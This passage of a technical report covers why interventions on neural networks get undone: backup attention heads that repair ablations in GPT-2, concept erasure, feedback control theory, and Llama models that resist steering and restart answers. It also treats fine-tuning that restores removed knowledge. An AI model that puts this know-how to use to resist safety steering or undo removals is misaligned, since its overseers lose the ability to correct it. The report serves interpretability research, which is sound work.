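| Margin at the output, including non-head contributions | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution nearly triples, and the margin falls by only 0.28. The backups are only part of the explanation, because the table also shows that the contribution of the other 133 heads rises by 1.16 logits, slightly more than the backups' 1.11. These 133 include the negative heads, which now suppress the right name less.

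Ablating the backups along with the name movers, eleven heads in all, lowers the margin by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects (0.67). This joint ablation holds much better than ablating the name movers alone, but it doesn't remove the behavior. The remaining margin of 1.27 is equivalent to odds of about 3.6 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the model's accuracy on the task is still 71%.

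The researchers then hid the backup labels and ranked the 141 candidates by score. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head; guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.758 for ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers had been removed. The top eight heads included four of the eight labeled backups, and the top twenty included about six.

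The figures for rival methods differ between versions of the paper. In the latest version, the detailed tables give 0.665 for the best gradient-based score from the intact model, but the abstract still gives 0.815. Two other signals from the intact model do much better: attention to the right name reaches 0.96, and how closely a head's output grows and shrinks with the name movers' output reaches 0.93. The standard scores therefore do have a blind spot, but on this circuit a researcher could have found the backups without ablating anything.

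A ranking like this might pick out heads that react to any damage. To check, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall effect on the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC dropped to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed.

The backups also compensate more as the name movers get weaker. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average damage from removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are nearly equal, which fits the linear responses that Ahmad and colleagues found. The backups will therefore partly compensate for even a partial ablation.

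To test whether the selected heads are responsible for the repair, the researchers ablated the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight labeled backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27. But a large drop does not prove that a set contains the backups, because freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient method lowered the margin by 1.36, and none of them was a labeled backup.

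Gong and colleagues therefore also checked whether removing the selected heads along with the name movers has the same effect as removing the labeled backups with them. On average the two margins differed by 0.99 per prompt, which is only modestly better than the 1.24 for random heads. The selected heads did better as an addition to a circuit that lacked the backups. The circuit's incompleteness, meaning the gap between its response to losing the name movers and the full model's response, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 in the latest version's tables. (The abstract has 0.75 and 0.21.)

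### Weaker evidence beyond this circuit

No other circuit has a comparable set of labeled backups, so Gong and colleagues had to measure repair directly elsewhere. They removed a primary set, froze one other head at its output from the intact model, and counted any further loss as repair by that head. They did this for four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 small, with three prompt formats each. The ranking by conditional co-ablation correlated positively with the ranking by measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases. But the average rank correlation was only 0.123, and even for the name movers it was 0.204, so a researcher who used the ranking to find the heads that repair most would often be wrong.

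The researchers also tried eight other models, on sequences of random tokens that repeat once. They took each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set and ablated ten more heads chosen by the method. In all eight models, this did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as ablating ten random heads. But ablating the model's next ten induction heads did more damage than the method's choice in three of the eight, and one gradient-based score did slightly better than the method on average. Rushing and Nanda had reported that induction heads seem not to be repaired, so this test may measure duplicated work more than backups.

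### Parallel work and delayed work

Two other lines of research look for parallel routes without starting from a primary set. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections in a circuit into three types of gate. An OR gate works if any input is present, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. They probe each connection in two ways. Noising starts from the original sentence and replaces one signal with its value from an altered sentence. Denoising starts from the altered sentence and restores one original signal. For a gate with two inputs and a normal output of 2, the results would be:

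| Gate | Output lost by noising one input | Output regained by denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 2 |
| AND | 2 | 0 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 |

Most circuit searches use only noising, so they miss some or all of each OR gate. Chen and colleagues search with both noising and denoising, and classify a connection as part of an OR gate if only denoising finds it. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates they found on the Mary and John task almost always joined heads with the same function. Removing circuits found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits of equal size found by noising alone. The classification is only reliable if both searches keep about the same number of connections. Otherwise it misclassifies some ADDER connections as one of the other types.

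Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why the two probes disagree. They prove that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

where the interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The interaction can be nearly as large as the effect itself. Restoring head 9.9, a name mover, in an altered sentence raises the margin by 2.575, the most of any head. Replacing its output in the original sentence lowers the margin by only 0.294, which puts it twelfth.

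Four of the eight backups show the same pattern, ranking between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising. When the researchers ablated the name movers, the effects of three of these four heads changed by at most 0.02, which suggests that the name movers do not cover for those three. The same ablation raised the effect of a different backup, head 10.2, from 0.05 to 0.31, although that head had looked minor by both denoising and noising.

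A likely reason is that denoising restores a component's output from the intact run, so it can find only components that were already contributing in that run. It can reveal components that contribute in parallel, but it can miss a head that starts contributing only after another has failed. Finding such a head requires causing the failure first, as conditional co-ablation does.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that removing more heads can do less harm. They replaced head outputs with those from sentences containing three unrelated names. Replacing the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is gone, so replacing them too raises the margin by 1.08. Adding more components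 isn't enough to make an ablation hold, so a researcher has to measure the effect of the whole set.

### Holding the rest of the model still

A researcher can also leave the backups in place and prevent them from responding to the ablation. The most complete version freezes every later component at its output from the intact run. Those components then can't repair the damage, so the ablation's total effect equals its direct effect, apart from any change in the final normalization.

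Freezing everything has a serious drawback, because it also blocks the ablation's ordinary effects. Suppose a head in layer 3 marks a name as repeated and a head in layer 9 uses that mark. If the researcher ablates the first head and freezes the second, the second still contributes as if the mark were there. When an early component has almost no direct effect, ablating it with everything later frozen does almost nothing. Freezing also puts the model in a state that no real input would produce, with later outputs that don't match their inputs. Freezing only the suspected backups, as Gong and colleagues did, avoids much of this but requires knowing which heads they are.

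Freezing the normalization scale is a milder step that prevents repair by normalization but still lets heads and neurons respond. When Gong and colleagues fixed this scale throughout GPT-2 small, the AUC for finding backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The labeled backups kept about 80% of their growth, so most of their response did not come from rescaling. Freezing the scale does make the model's behavior slightly less realistic, because the model divides its vectors by a number that no longer matches their length.

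Path patching is narrower still, because it changes a component's output along a single route. A researcher can change what head 9.9 sends directly to the output while every other component still receives the original signal. The backups don't respond because they don't receive the change. This also means path patching shows what one route carries but doesn't remove the component's information from the model. Each route needs a separate test, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends starting with coarse patches and using path patching last.

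Researchers who trace circuits of features sometimes clamp a feature over a range of layers. They compute in advance what the MLP outputs would be if the feature had a different value, and hold the outputs at those values throughout the range. For example, when a model is about to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group", a researcher could reverse the features for "Digital" in several layers at once, so that the MLPs in those layers cannot offset the change. Layers after the range respond as usual.

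The choice of range involves the same tradeoff as freezing. A short range leaves later layers more room to compensate, but if the range is long enough to include the features that turn "Digital" into a letter of the abbreviation, the clamp holds those features at their old values and the effect shrinks. Researchers often also hold attention patterns fixed, so heads can't compensate by attending elsewhere. They often have to push a feature well below zero to change the prediction, probably because the feature captures only part of the mechanism. Pushing that hard takes the model further from anything it would do on its own.

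### Erasing a concept at every layer

All of these methods start from a list of components, whereas concept erasure removes the information itself from the residual stream, whichever component put it there. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, has been the main method since its release. Its central result is that no linear classifier can detect a concept if and only if every class has the same average vector. For example, making the average vectors of nouns and verbs equal is enough to hide the difference between them from any linear classifier.

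LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change to the vectors, using the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

LEACE first subtracts the overall average μ from a vector x. W then rescales the result so that all directions vary equally and independently, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Finally, LEACE subtracts the resulting vector from x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a concept with two values.

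The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but a language model's layers are nonlinear. Suppose after erasure every verb has the value 2 along some direction, while half the nouns have 0 and the other half have 4. Nouns and verbs both average 2, so a linear classifier does no better than one that ignores the vector. But two neurons that together measure the distance from 2 can separate nouns from verbs perfectly, and their output would put the concept back into the residual stream in a form that any later layer can read.

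*LEACE* therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from the activations at each layer in turn. The paper used this to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech. If one layer reconstructs the difference between nouns and verbs, the next eraser removes it again. Scrubbing gives later layers far less opportunity to restore the concept than a single erasure does, but a layer can still recover the concept and use it internally before the next eraser acts.

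Erasure can also remove information the researcher wanted to keep, because anything that correlates with the concept loses some of its signal. Repeating the erasure at every layer gives these errors more chances to build up. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied LEACE separately at each of the 12 layers of BERT-base, an older language model. The erasures passed 8 of 11 checks for whether they affected only the intended behavior. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on a task that depends on negation from 59% to 45.7%. Across the deeper layers, the same erasure slightly improved performance on average, because in some layers it removed misleading similarities between sentences. A newer method, SPLINCE, keeps LEACE's linear guarantee while preserving the correlation between the vectors and a task the researcher wants to protect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* still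 uses LEACE as its main eraser.

### Cutting every route

A forward pass has no feedback loops to break, so an ablation at this time scale must be a cut, meaning a set of changes that blocks every route by which the information can reach the output. In the OR gate, A and B form a cut only together.

In a real model, removing a few heads is unlikely to block every path, because the residual stream carries information past every component to all the later ones. For example, removing eleven heads still left 71% accuracy. Scrubbing every layer comes closer because it acts on the residual stream itself, but only for information that a linear classifier could read.

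Removing more heads also raises the risk of side effects. Gong and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when predictions are unchanged, to measure how far each ablation shifted the model's predictions on unrelated text. They removed the name movers together with one of three sets of heads. The divergence was 0.09 with the labeled backups, 0.14 with the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, and 0.47 with those chosen by the gradient method.

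Which method to use depends on why the researcher is ablating. Freezing and path patching work well for measuring what a component contributes, where an artificial state is acceptable. They are awkward for keeping a behavior out of a running model, because they need the intact model's activity on each new input. The researcher has to run the model twice and feed some of the original signal back in. Joint ablation and layer-by-layer erasure need no second run. Once the researcher has chosen the components or fitted the erasers, they can use the same intervention on any text.

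## Feedback loops: how they cancel an intervention and where to break them

Text generation and training contain feedback loops, unlike a single forward pass, so an intervention's effects can feed back and counteract it. How much of the effect remains depends on where the intervention enters the loop.

### How negative feedback cancels a push

*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) illustrates feedback with the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine spins balls around an axis. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and open valves that release steam, so the pressure falls and the engine slows down. In general, a feedback controller measures an output, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference.

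Let y be the output, r the target and d a constant push from outside. In the simplest case, the controller contributes L times the difference between target and output:

y = L(r − y) + d.

L is the loop gain, the strength with which a change in the output comes back around the loop to oppose itself. Solving for y gives

y = rL/(1 + L) + d/(1 + L).

Suppose the loop gain L is 4 and the target is 0. A push of 10 moves the output by only 2, because the controller contributes −8. Moving the output by 10 takes a push of 50, and the controller then contributes −40. If someone instead raises the target to 10 without pushing, the output rises to 8. The output therefore moves by 20% of a push, but by 80% of a change in the target. With a loop gain of 99, the figures would be 1% and 99%.

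An integral controller, which adds up the error over time, removes the effect of a constant push completely. Suppose the output is y = u + d, where u is the controller's contribution and d is the push, and u changes at each step by half the current error. With a target of 0 and a push of 10, the output goes 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on towards 0. It can't settle anywhere else, because u keeps changing as long as there is any error. At the end u is −10, which exactly cancels the push. If the push then stops, u is still −10, so the output swings to −10 before it recovers. Integral control doesn't fully cancel a push that keeps growing; in this example, a push that grew by 1 at every step would leave the output off target by 2.

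Someone who wants to move the output for good therefore has better options than pushing on it:

- **The target.** A change here passes through almost in full, and with integral control it passes through completely.
- **The sensor.** If the sensor reads b too high, the output settles lower by bL/(1 + L), which is 80% of b when L is 4.
- **The loop.** Cutting it sets L to 0, so the whole push survives. So does every other disturbance, and the output no longer follows the target.

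Holding the output fixed is different from pushing on it, because the loop can't undo the change. If a much stronger motor turned the engine's shaft at a fixed speed, the governor would still open and close its valves, but the speed would stay the same for as long as the motor held it.

### The same symptom without a loop

An intervention can have a small effect for reasons other than feedback. For example, a heating system might read the outdoor temperature and turn up the boiler by a fixed rule when the weather gets colder, which engineers call feedforward compensation. The rule could cancel 80% of the effect of a cold day, as a thermostat with a loop gain of 4 would. But the system doesn't measure the room's temperature, so it doesn't respond to an open window, whereas a thermostat responds to both the cold day and the window. Redundancy can also make the effect small. If either of two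 boilers can heat a building alone, switching one off doesn't change the temperature.

Each case needs a different remedy. Resetting the target works only if a thermostat controls the heating. One can get around feedforward compensation by disconnecting the outdoor sensor or by intervening at a point the rule doesn't take as input, such as the window. If there are two boilers, one has to switch off both.

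An experimenter can distinguish feedback from feedforward compensation by applying the push while separately holding the measured output at its normal value. A feedback controller then has no error to respond to, while a feedforward compensator still responds because it reads the cause of the disturbance rather than the output. Self-repair within a forward pass can only be feedforward compensation or redundancy. In Rushing and Nanda's example of partial erasure, the later component reads the earlier one directly and has no information about the final output.

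### Holding the nodes that every loop passes through

The loop-gain formula describes one loop with a known gain. Real networks have many overlapping loops, and usually nobody has measured their gains. Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues proved in 2013 that for a broad class of systems the wiring diagram alone is enough to identify which nodes to control. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (Zañudo, Yang and Albert, 2016) explains the theorem and extends it.

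The diagram has an arrow from one node to another if the first affects how fast the second changes. A feedback vertex set is a set of nodes that includes at least one from every loop, so removing the set leaves no loops. An attractor is a behavior that the system settles into by itself, either a steady state or a repeating cycle. The theorem has three main conditions:

- Each node's rate of change depends smoothly on its own value and on its inputs.
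- Each node decays, meaning that for fixed inputs a higher value makes it rise more slowly or fall faster. A node that breaks this rule counts as having a loop to itself.
- No value grows without limit.

By the theorem, if any two histories of the same system come to agree on the nodes of a feedback vertex set under these conditions, they will come to agree on every other node too, whatever the exact functions are. For any set that misses a loop, this fails for some choice of functions.

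This gives a method of control. The researcher chooses an attractor as the target and holds the nodes of the feedback vertex set at the values they have in it. If the attractor is a cycle, the held nodes follow their part of the cycle. The rest of the network then has to reach the target, for these reasons:

1. The held nodes no longer respond to their inputs, so no loop is left among the other nodes.
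2. A network without loops has only one long-run behavior. Nodes whose inputs are all held settle first because they decay, then the nodes that depend on those settle, and so on down the network.
3. The target attractor is still a possible behavior, since the held values match it. As only one long-run behavior exists, it must be the target.

Zañudo and colleagues also hold source nodes, which have no incoming arrows, at their target values. They point out that a source can represent an outside condition, such as a chemical signal around a cell, and that changing it can create or remove attractors. Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues had assumed that source nodes settle by themselves.

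Holding the nodes is an override, like the motor on the engine's shaft. The theorem doesn't cover merely pushing them, and it provides no way to reach a state that isn't already an attractor.

### A small network, with a hub added

Consider an invented network in which A and B inhibit each other while B and C activate each other. These rules describe how fast each node changes:

- A changes at the rate (1 − B) − A.
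- C changes at the rate B − C.
- B changes at the rate s(C − A) − B, where s rises smoothly but steeply from 0 to 1 as C − A passes 0.5.

After rounding, the network has two stable states. A is 1 and the others are 0 in the first, and these values are swapped in the second. Both loops reinforce whichever state the network is in, because two inhibitions in a row amount to an activation. B is on both loops, so B alone is a feedback vertex set. The table shows what happens when a researcher tries to move the network from the first state to the second by holding one node.

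| Node held | A settles at | B settles at | C settles at | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| C at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

When the researcher releases B, C − A is 1, which keeps B at 1. The loops that would have undone a weaker intervention now keep the network in its new state. When the researcher releases A or C instead, the network returns to its original state.

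Suppose B also activates a node D, which activates twenty more nodes that affect nothing else. D is the hub, with 21 links to B's five, but it is on no loop. If the researcher holds D at 0 in the new state, the twenty nodes switch off and A, B and C don't change. When the researcher releases D, B switches it back on and the twenty nodes follow. So holding D changes many nodes, but only during the intervention, while holding B changes every node in the network and the change lasts. Hubs in real networks often lie on loops, since each extra link may close one. But the number of links a node has doesn't show which loops holding it would break.

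### How many nodes this takes

Zañudo and colleagues calculated the control set for several dozen real networks. It ranged from about 1% of the nodes in one yeast gene network to 99.8% in a network of trust between users of the website Slashdot. Most of the Slashdot links run in both directions, and each such pair forms a two-node loop that needs its own control, so applying the theorem to a network like this means controlling nearly every node.

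A particular system can often be controlled with fewer nodes than the theorem requires, because the theorem has to cover every possible choice of functions. In a model of the genes that divide a fruit-fly embryo into segments, the full control set had 52 nodes, but holding 16 of them was enough to produce the normal pattern from 100 random starting points. Newby, Zañudo and Albert (2023), in *Structure-based approach can identify driver nodes in ensembles of biologically-inspired Boolean networks*, tested smaller sets more systematically. They generated nine networks with at least 30 on-off nodes each, and gave every network 100 different sets of rules. The feedback vertex sets had five to nine nodes. The researchers ranked subsets of these by how widely a disturbance would spread from them through the network's connections. In every network, at least one of the five top-ranked single nodes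 gave strong control under 90% or more of the rule sets. Almost all the top-ranked subsets of three nodes did the same.

This combines the two strategies by picking well-placed nodes from among those on loops. The evidence comes from simulations whose wiring and rules imitate those of published cell models, so it may not apply to other kinds of networks.

### Choosing the fate of a cell

The most direct test of the theorem used sea squirt (ascidian) embryos. In *Controlling Cell Fate Specification System by Key Genes Determined from Network Structure*, Kobayashi, Maeda and colleagues (2018) started from a map of the 92 genes and signals, connected by 328 links, that decide which of seven tissues an embryonic cell will become. The map's smallest feedback vertex sets contain only five nodes. The researchers chose one made up of four genes and the Erk signaling pathway.

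They worked with single cells to keep signals between cells from complicating the result, using a drug that stops cells from dividing but not their nuclei. They then forced each of the five nodes up or down in all 32 combinations, and measured marker genes for the seven tissues in 734 embryos. In 22 combinations, the markers of a single tissue predominated, and these combinations covered six of the seven tissues. Embryos given the same combination nearly always had the same outcome, but 52 embryos that got only the drug varied widely. Nineteen showed the pattern of epidermis, 21 of brain and three of nerve cord, while the other nine showed mixed patterns or almost none.

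Controlling only part of the set wasn't enough. When the researchers suppressed the four genes and left Erk alone, embryos varied again. Raising only one gene, *Zic-r.b*, produced brain markers in some embryos, mesenchyme (a type of connective tissue) in others, and both in the rest.

The missing tissue was muscle. Kobayashi, Maeda and colleagues suspected that the map lacked a link, so in a follow-up, *Using linkage logic theory to control dynamics of a gene regulatory network* (2021), they added 3,115 hypothetical links to it one at a time. They found 70 that would change the feedback vertex sets, and six of those links involved genes active in muscle. Another study had recently confirmed one of the six links. With that link in the map, the smallest feedback vertex sets had six nodes, and controlling six nodes produced all seven tissues, even in embryos whose cells divided normally.

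A single missing link out of more than 300 had made one outcome unreachable. The same could happen in any network whose wiring researchers know only in part. This also makes the theorem hard to refute by experiment, because researchers can always attribute a failure to a faulty map. Another possible explanation for the muscle result is that the single-cell method itself prevented the muscle program from starting.

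The evidence for control is good, but the evidence that the loops are the reason is weaker. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the full set with parts of it, but they don't report testing five other influential genes instead. Forcing the nodes also didn't completely reproduce natural cells. Of the genes more active in natural notochord (the rod that supports the larva's tail) than in mesenchyme, only about a quarter were also more active in the corresponding forced embryos. One key notochord gene was about 13 times as active as in natural tissue, perhaps because the researchers kept forcing the nodes throughout.

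### A cancer drug undone by feedback

Feedback in the Erk pathway also defeated an intervention in a well-documented medical case. In human cells, a surface receptor called EGFR activates a protein called RAS, which activates RAF proteins, including BRAF. RAF proteins activate MEK, which activates ERK, and ERK signals the cell to grow and divide. About 8–12% of metastatic colorectal cancers have a mutation, V600E, that leaves BRAF permanently on.

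*Strategies for Overcoming Resistance in Tumours Harboring BRAF Mutations* reports that the BRAF inhibitor vemurafenib shrank tumors in 60–80% of patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, but in only 5% of those with BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer. In 2012, Prahallad and colleagues proposed that the drug works poorly in colorectal cancer because blocking BRAF reactivates EGFR.

In this loop, as *Similar but different* describes, active ERK restrains EGFR directly and also switches on genes for proteins that restrain signaling between the receptor and RAS. When the drug blocks BRAF, ERK activity falls and these restraints lift. According to *Recent and Future Strategies to Overcome Resistance to Targeted Therapies and Immunotherapies*, EGFR then drives up RAS activity, and RAS makes RAF proteins join in pairs that the drug doesn't block, so ERK activity recovers. Melanoma cells have less active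 EGFR, which would explain why the drug keeps working longer in them.

In the formula, ERK activity is the output and the BRAF inhibitor is a push on it. Blocking EGFR as well should cut the loop. The BEACON trial tested this combination in 665 patients whose mutated cancer had progressed after earlier treatment. *Targeting BRAF V600E in metastatic colorectal cancer* gives these results for the BRAF inhibitor encorafenib and the EGFR antibody cetuximab, with or without the MEK inhibitor binimetinib.

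| Outcome in BEACON | BRAF and EGFR blocked | BRAF, EGFR and MEK blocked | Control: cetuximab with chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumors shrank | 20% | 26% | 2% |
| Median time to progression or death | 4.2 months | 4.3 months | 1.5 months |
| Median survival | 8.4 months | 9.0 months | 5.4 months |

The control group also received the EGFR antibody, so blocking EGFR without BRAF isn't enough. Adding a third drug further down the same chain helped little. *Colorectal Cancer Heterogeneity and the Impact on Precision Medicine and Therapy Efficacy* reports that after six more months of follow-up, median survival was 9.3 months with either combination and 5.9 months in the control group. The trial had no group on encorafenib alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from cutting the loop. Better evidence comes from BRAF inhibitors given without an EGFR blocker,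 which have worked poorly in this cancer even in combination with MEK inhibitors.

The BREAKWATER trial tested the combination in patients who had not yet been treated for metastatic disease. Kopetz, Yoshino and colleagues (2025), in *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer*, compared 236 patients who received both drugs plus chemotherapy with 243 on standard treatment. Among the first 110 patients in each group, tumors shrank in 60.9% of those on the combination plus chemotherapy and 40.0% of those on standard treatment. In later results, reported in *Eastern Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference 2025*, median survival was 30.3 months compared with 15.1, and median time to progression or death was 12.8 months compared with 7.1. Kopetz and colleagues say nobody yet knows which mechanisms produce the advantage over chemotherapy alone.

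Doubling survival is a large gain, but most of these cancers still progress. Reactivated EGFR also activates a parallel growth pathway, PI3K, and laboratory work has found several other proteins that may carry the feedback from BRAF to EGFR. Biologists have studied this network for decades, yet blocking a known loop only delayed the reversal.

### The one loop in a model that is writing

The application to language models below is derived for this report and has not been published. A single forward pass has no loops, so its feedback vertex set is empty. With the weights fixed, the only source nodes are the input tokens, and setting them determines every value inside the model. But this doesn't help someone who wants to ablate a head, because ablation creates a state that the intact network would not reach from that input.

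In a diagram of a model that is writing, each component appears once, and an arrow connects it to every component that its output at one token can affect at the same token or a later one. For example, heads in layer 10 at the sixth token can attend back to the fifth token and read what a head in layer 9 wrote there. Other heads in layer 9 can't, because they read the vectors that entered layer 9, before any head in that layer had added its output. Heads in layer 3 read an even earlier version. Attention therefore moves information across the text only from lower layers to higher ones.

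The only path from the top of the model back to the bottom is the token the model picks, which becomes the next input. Removing this token from the diagram leaves no loops, so this single node is a feedback vertex set for the whole process, however many layers the model has. When a model uses a tool, such as search, and reads the results, the loop goes through the outside world but still starts with tokens the model wrote. This argument applies to standard transformers and would fail for a model that passes its final vector directly to the next step.

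This node is a narrow channel. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each choice of token carries at most 16 bits, while the residual stream of GPT-2 small holds 768 numbers at every position. An intervention in layer 9 can cause a response in layer 9 itself only if some of its effect passes through this channel into the text.

The theorem has almost no practical use, because controlling the node means choosing every token, and a developer who does that has written the text without the model. A developer could choose only some tokens, for example by supplying the first words of an answer, but the loop would still operate on the rest, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

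The theorem's conditions also fail in several ways:

- **Smoothness.** A tiny change in the logits can switch the chosen token to a different one, and models usually pick tokens partly at random. This may be the least serious failure, since Newby and colleagues apply the same approach to on-off networks.
- **Decay.** Earlier tokens don't fade. A model can attend to the first sentence of a long answer as easily as to the last one, so two texts that become identical from some point on can still leave the model in different states.
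- **Attractors.** Most answers end before the model settles into anything. A model stuck repeating one phrase does resemble a steady state, but it is hardly a useful target.

The conclusion about tokens still holds, for a simpler reason. A model's text, its weights and any intervention together determine its internal state.

The derivation does help with diagnosis. If a steered model drifts back to its original subject, a researcher can remove the loop by running it again with the steering on but feeding it a fixed text in place of its own choices. Any weakening of the steering that remains must come from later layers, at the same token or at later ones. The part that disappears depended on the model reading its own words. This test would suit McKenzie and colleagues' model, which wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Feedback through text can also reinforce the steering, since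 a model that has begun to write about cooking has more text about cooking to continue from.

### Training as a loop

In training, the weights determine the error, and the error is used to update the weights. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a control loop, where the model is the system being controlled, people's judgments are the signal, and the learning algorithm is the controller.

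The comparison with integral control is even closer, because each update adds a small correction to the weights, which accumulate these corrections as u did in the earlier example. Suppose a weight w has a best value w*, and each update removes a tenth of the gap between them. If an edit moves w away from w* by 1, the gap is 0.9 after one update, 0.35 after ten and 0.005 after fifty. If an ablation instead subtracts a constant amount from the output, the remaining weights grow until the output is right again. Lo, Cohen and Barez saw a recovery of this kind when they retrained DistilBERT after disabling half of its neurons.

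The analogy has a limit. A controller corrects only what its sensor measures, and training measures errors only on its own data. If a forgotten fact never appears in that data, training has no error on it to correct, so the fact can return only as a by-product of other corrections.

A developer can act on the training loop at several points:

| Part of the loop | What a developer can change | Counterpart in a control system |
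|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove texts that would expose the missing knowledge, or supply different answers | Target |
| Measure of error | Leave chosen answers out of the calculation | Sensor |
| Weight updates | Freeze some weights, or block changes in chosen directions | Loop |
| Access to training | Keep the weights private and offer no fine-tuning | Loop |

If a developer freezes only some weights, training can still change the others to restore the lost function. The theorem doesn't help here either, because a weight keeps its value until an update changes it and so lacks the decay that the theorem requires. Each weight therefore counts as its own loop, and to satisfy the theorem a developer would have to freeze every weight, which means not training the model.

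All four options also assume that the developer runs the training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model uses their own data, measure of error and updates, so only the starting weights carry over and the developer's cuts to the old loop are lost. The most the developer can do is release weights from which training recovers the knowledge slowly, which lowers the gain of a future loop without cutting it.

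## Steering a model while it writes

Steering has to last for a whole answer. At every token, later layers can respond to the steering, and the model also reads everything it has already written while steered. McKenzie and colleagues studied these two effects together in the experiments where Llama-3.3-70B stopped partway through a list of body positions and went back to explaining probability. They call such recoveries endogenous steering resistance.

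### How often a model recovers

The researchers asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation, of five models: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For each answer, they picked a sparse-autoencoder feature at random, excluding features that the question already activates and features with abstract labels. They steered with that feature at every token and tuned the strength for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. Unsteered answers averaged about 91. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the responses and split them into separate attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over.

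Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. In about half of these, its last attempt scored higher than its first, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models started over in at most 1.2% of responses. Recovery was often incomplete. The list of body positions scored 0 and the later explanation of probability scored 75, but the explanation still included Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

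Restarts were most common when the steering strength was just below the tuned level. The origin of the direction mattered less than its strength. Directions made from the model's activations on random Wikipedia article titles gave a recovery rate of 3.6% over 278 responses.

These rates are small, but steering does provoke recovery, since unsteered models never started over. The rates don't measure a model's total resistance to steering because they miss silent recovery, where a response drifts back to the question without announcing it and so counts as a single attempt. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for silent recovery. A person rated 40 of the same responses and gave an average of only 3.3 to those the judge had scored at least 8 out of 10. The team dropped the measure, so nobody knows how common silent recovery was in these experiments.

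The gap between the models is also weak evidence about the effect of size, since only one model was large and it differed from the others in training and in the layer steered. A safety team would also usually steer towards something abstract, such as honesty, rather than a concrete topic like Hawaiian tourism. The researchers left out abstract features because models have trouble recognizing that kind of steering as abnormal. Recoveries from safety steering might therefore be rarer than 3.8%, but this experiment didn't test that.

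### What sets off a restart

A model might start over because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or because it reads off-topic text and corrects it. To test whether the text alone is enough to cause a restart, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to the same model as the start of its answer, with the steering off. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With the steering on, it started over in 2–3% of cases on the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

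So reading its own words is enough to make the model restart, and steering seems to weaken both the restart and the repair. The gap between the two restart rates is somewhat uncertain. The team needed long off-topic passages, so it left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. Leaving them out lowers the steered rate.

After a restart, the model has to stay on topic while the steering continues. On-topic text should help, because a model tends to continue with text similar to what it reads. The researchers used a simple relevance score to test how much it helps across 447 recoveries.

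| Text that the judge scored, all written under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| An answer with no earlier text to continue | 8.7 |
| A continuation of an on-topic passage that the model had written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by 21.8 points, a little under half of the recoveries' 45.8-point lead over the plain steered answers. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from the specific wording of the correction, from internal mechanisms that oppose the steering, or from both. Selection could also explain some of it, because each of the 447 recoveries had already scored better than the attempt before it, whereas the continuations of the on-topic passages include the failures.

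To look for features involved in restarting, the team also paired the model's answers with the right questions and then with the wrong ones, and picked out 26 features whose activity differed. It then set these features to zero during steering. In a separate test, it added a prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Responses with a restart | Responses that recovered |
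|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 associated features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features of similar activity set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |

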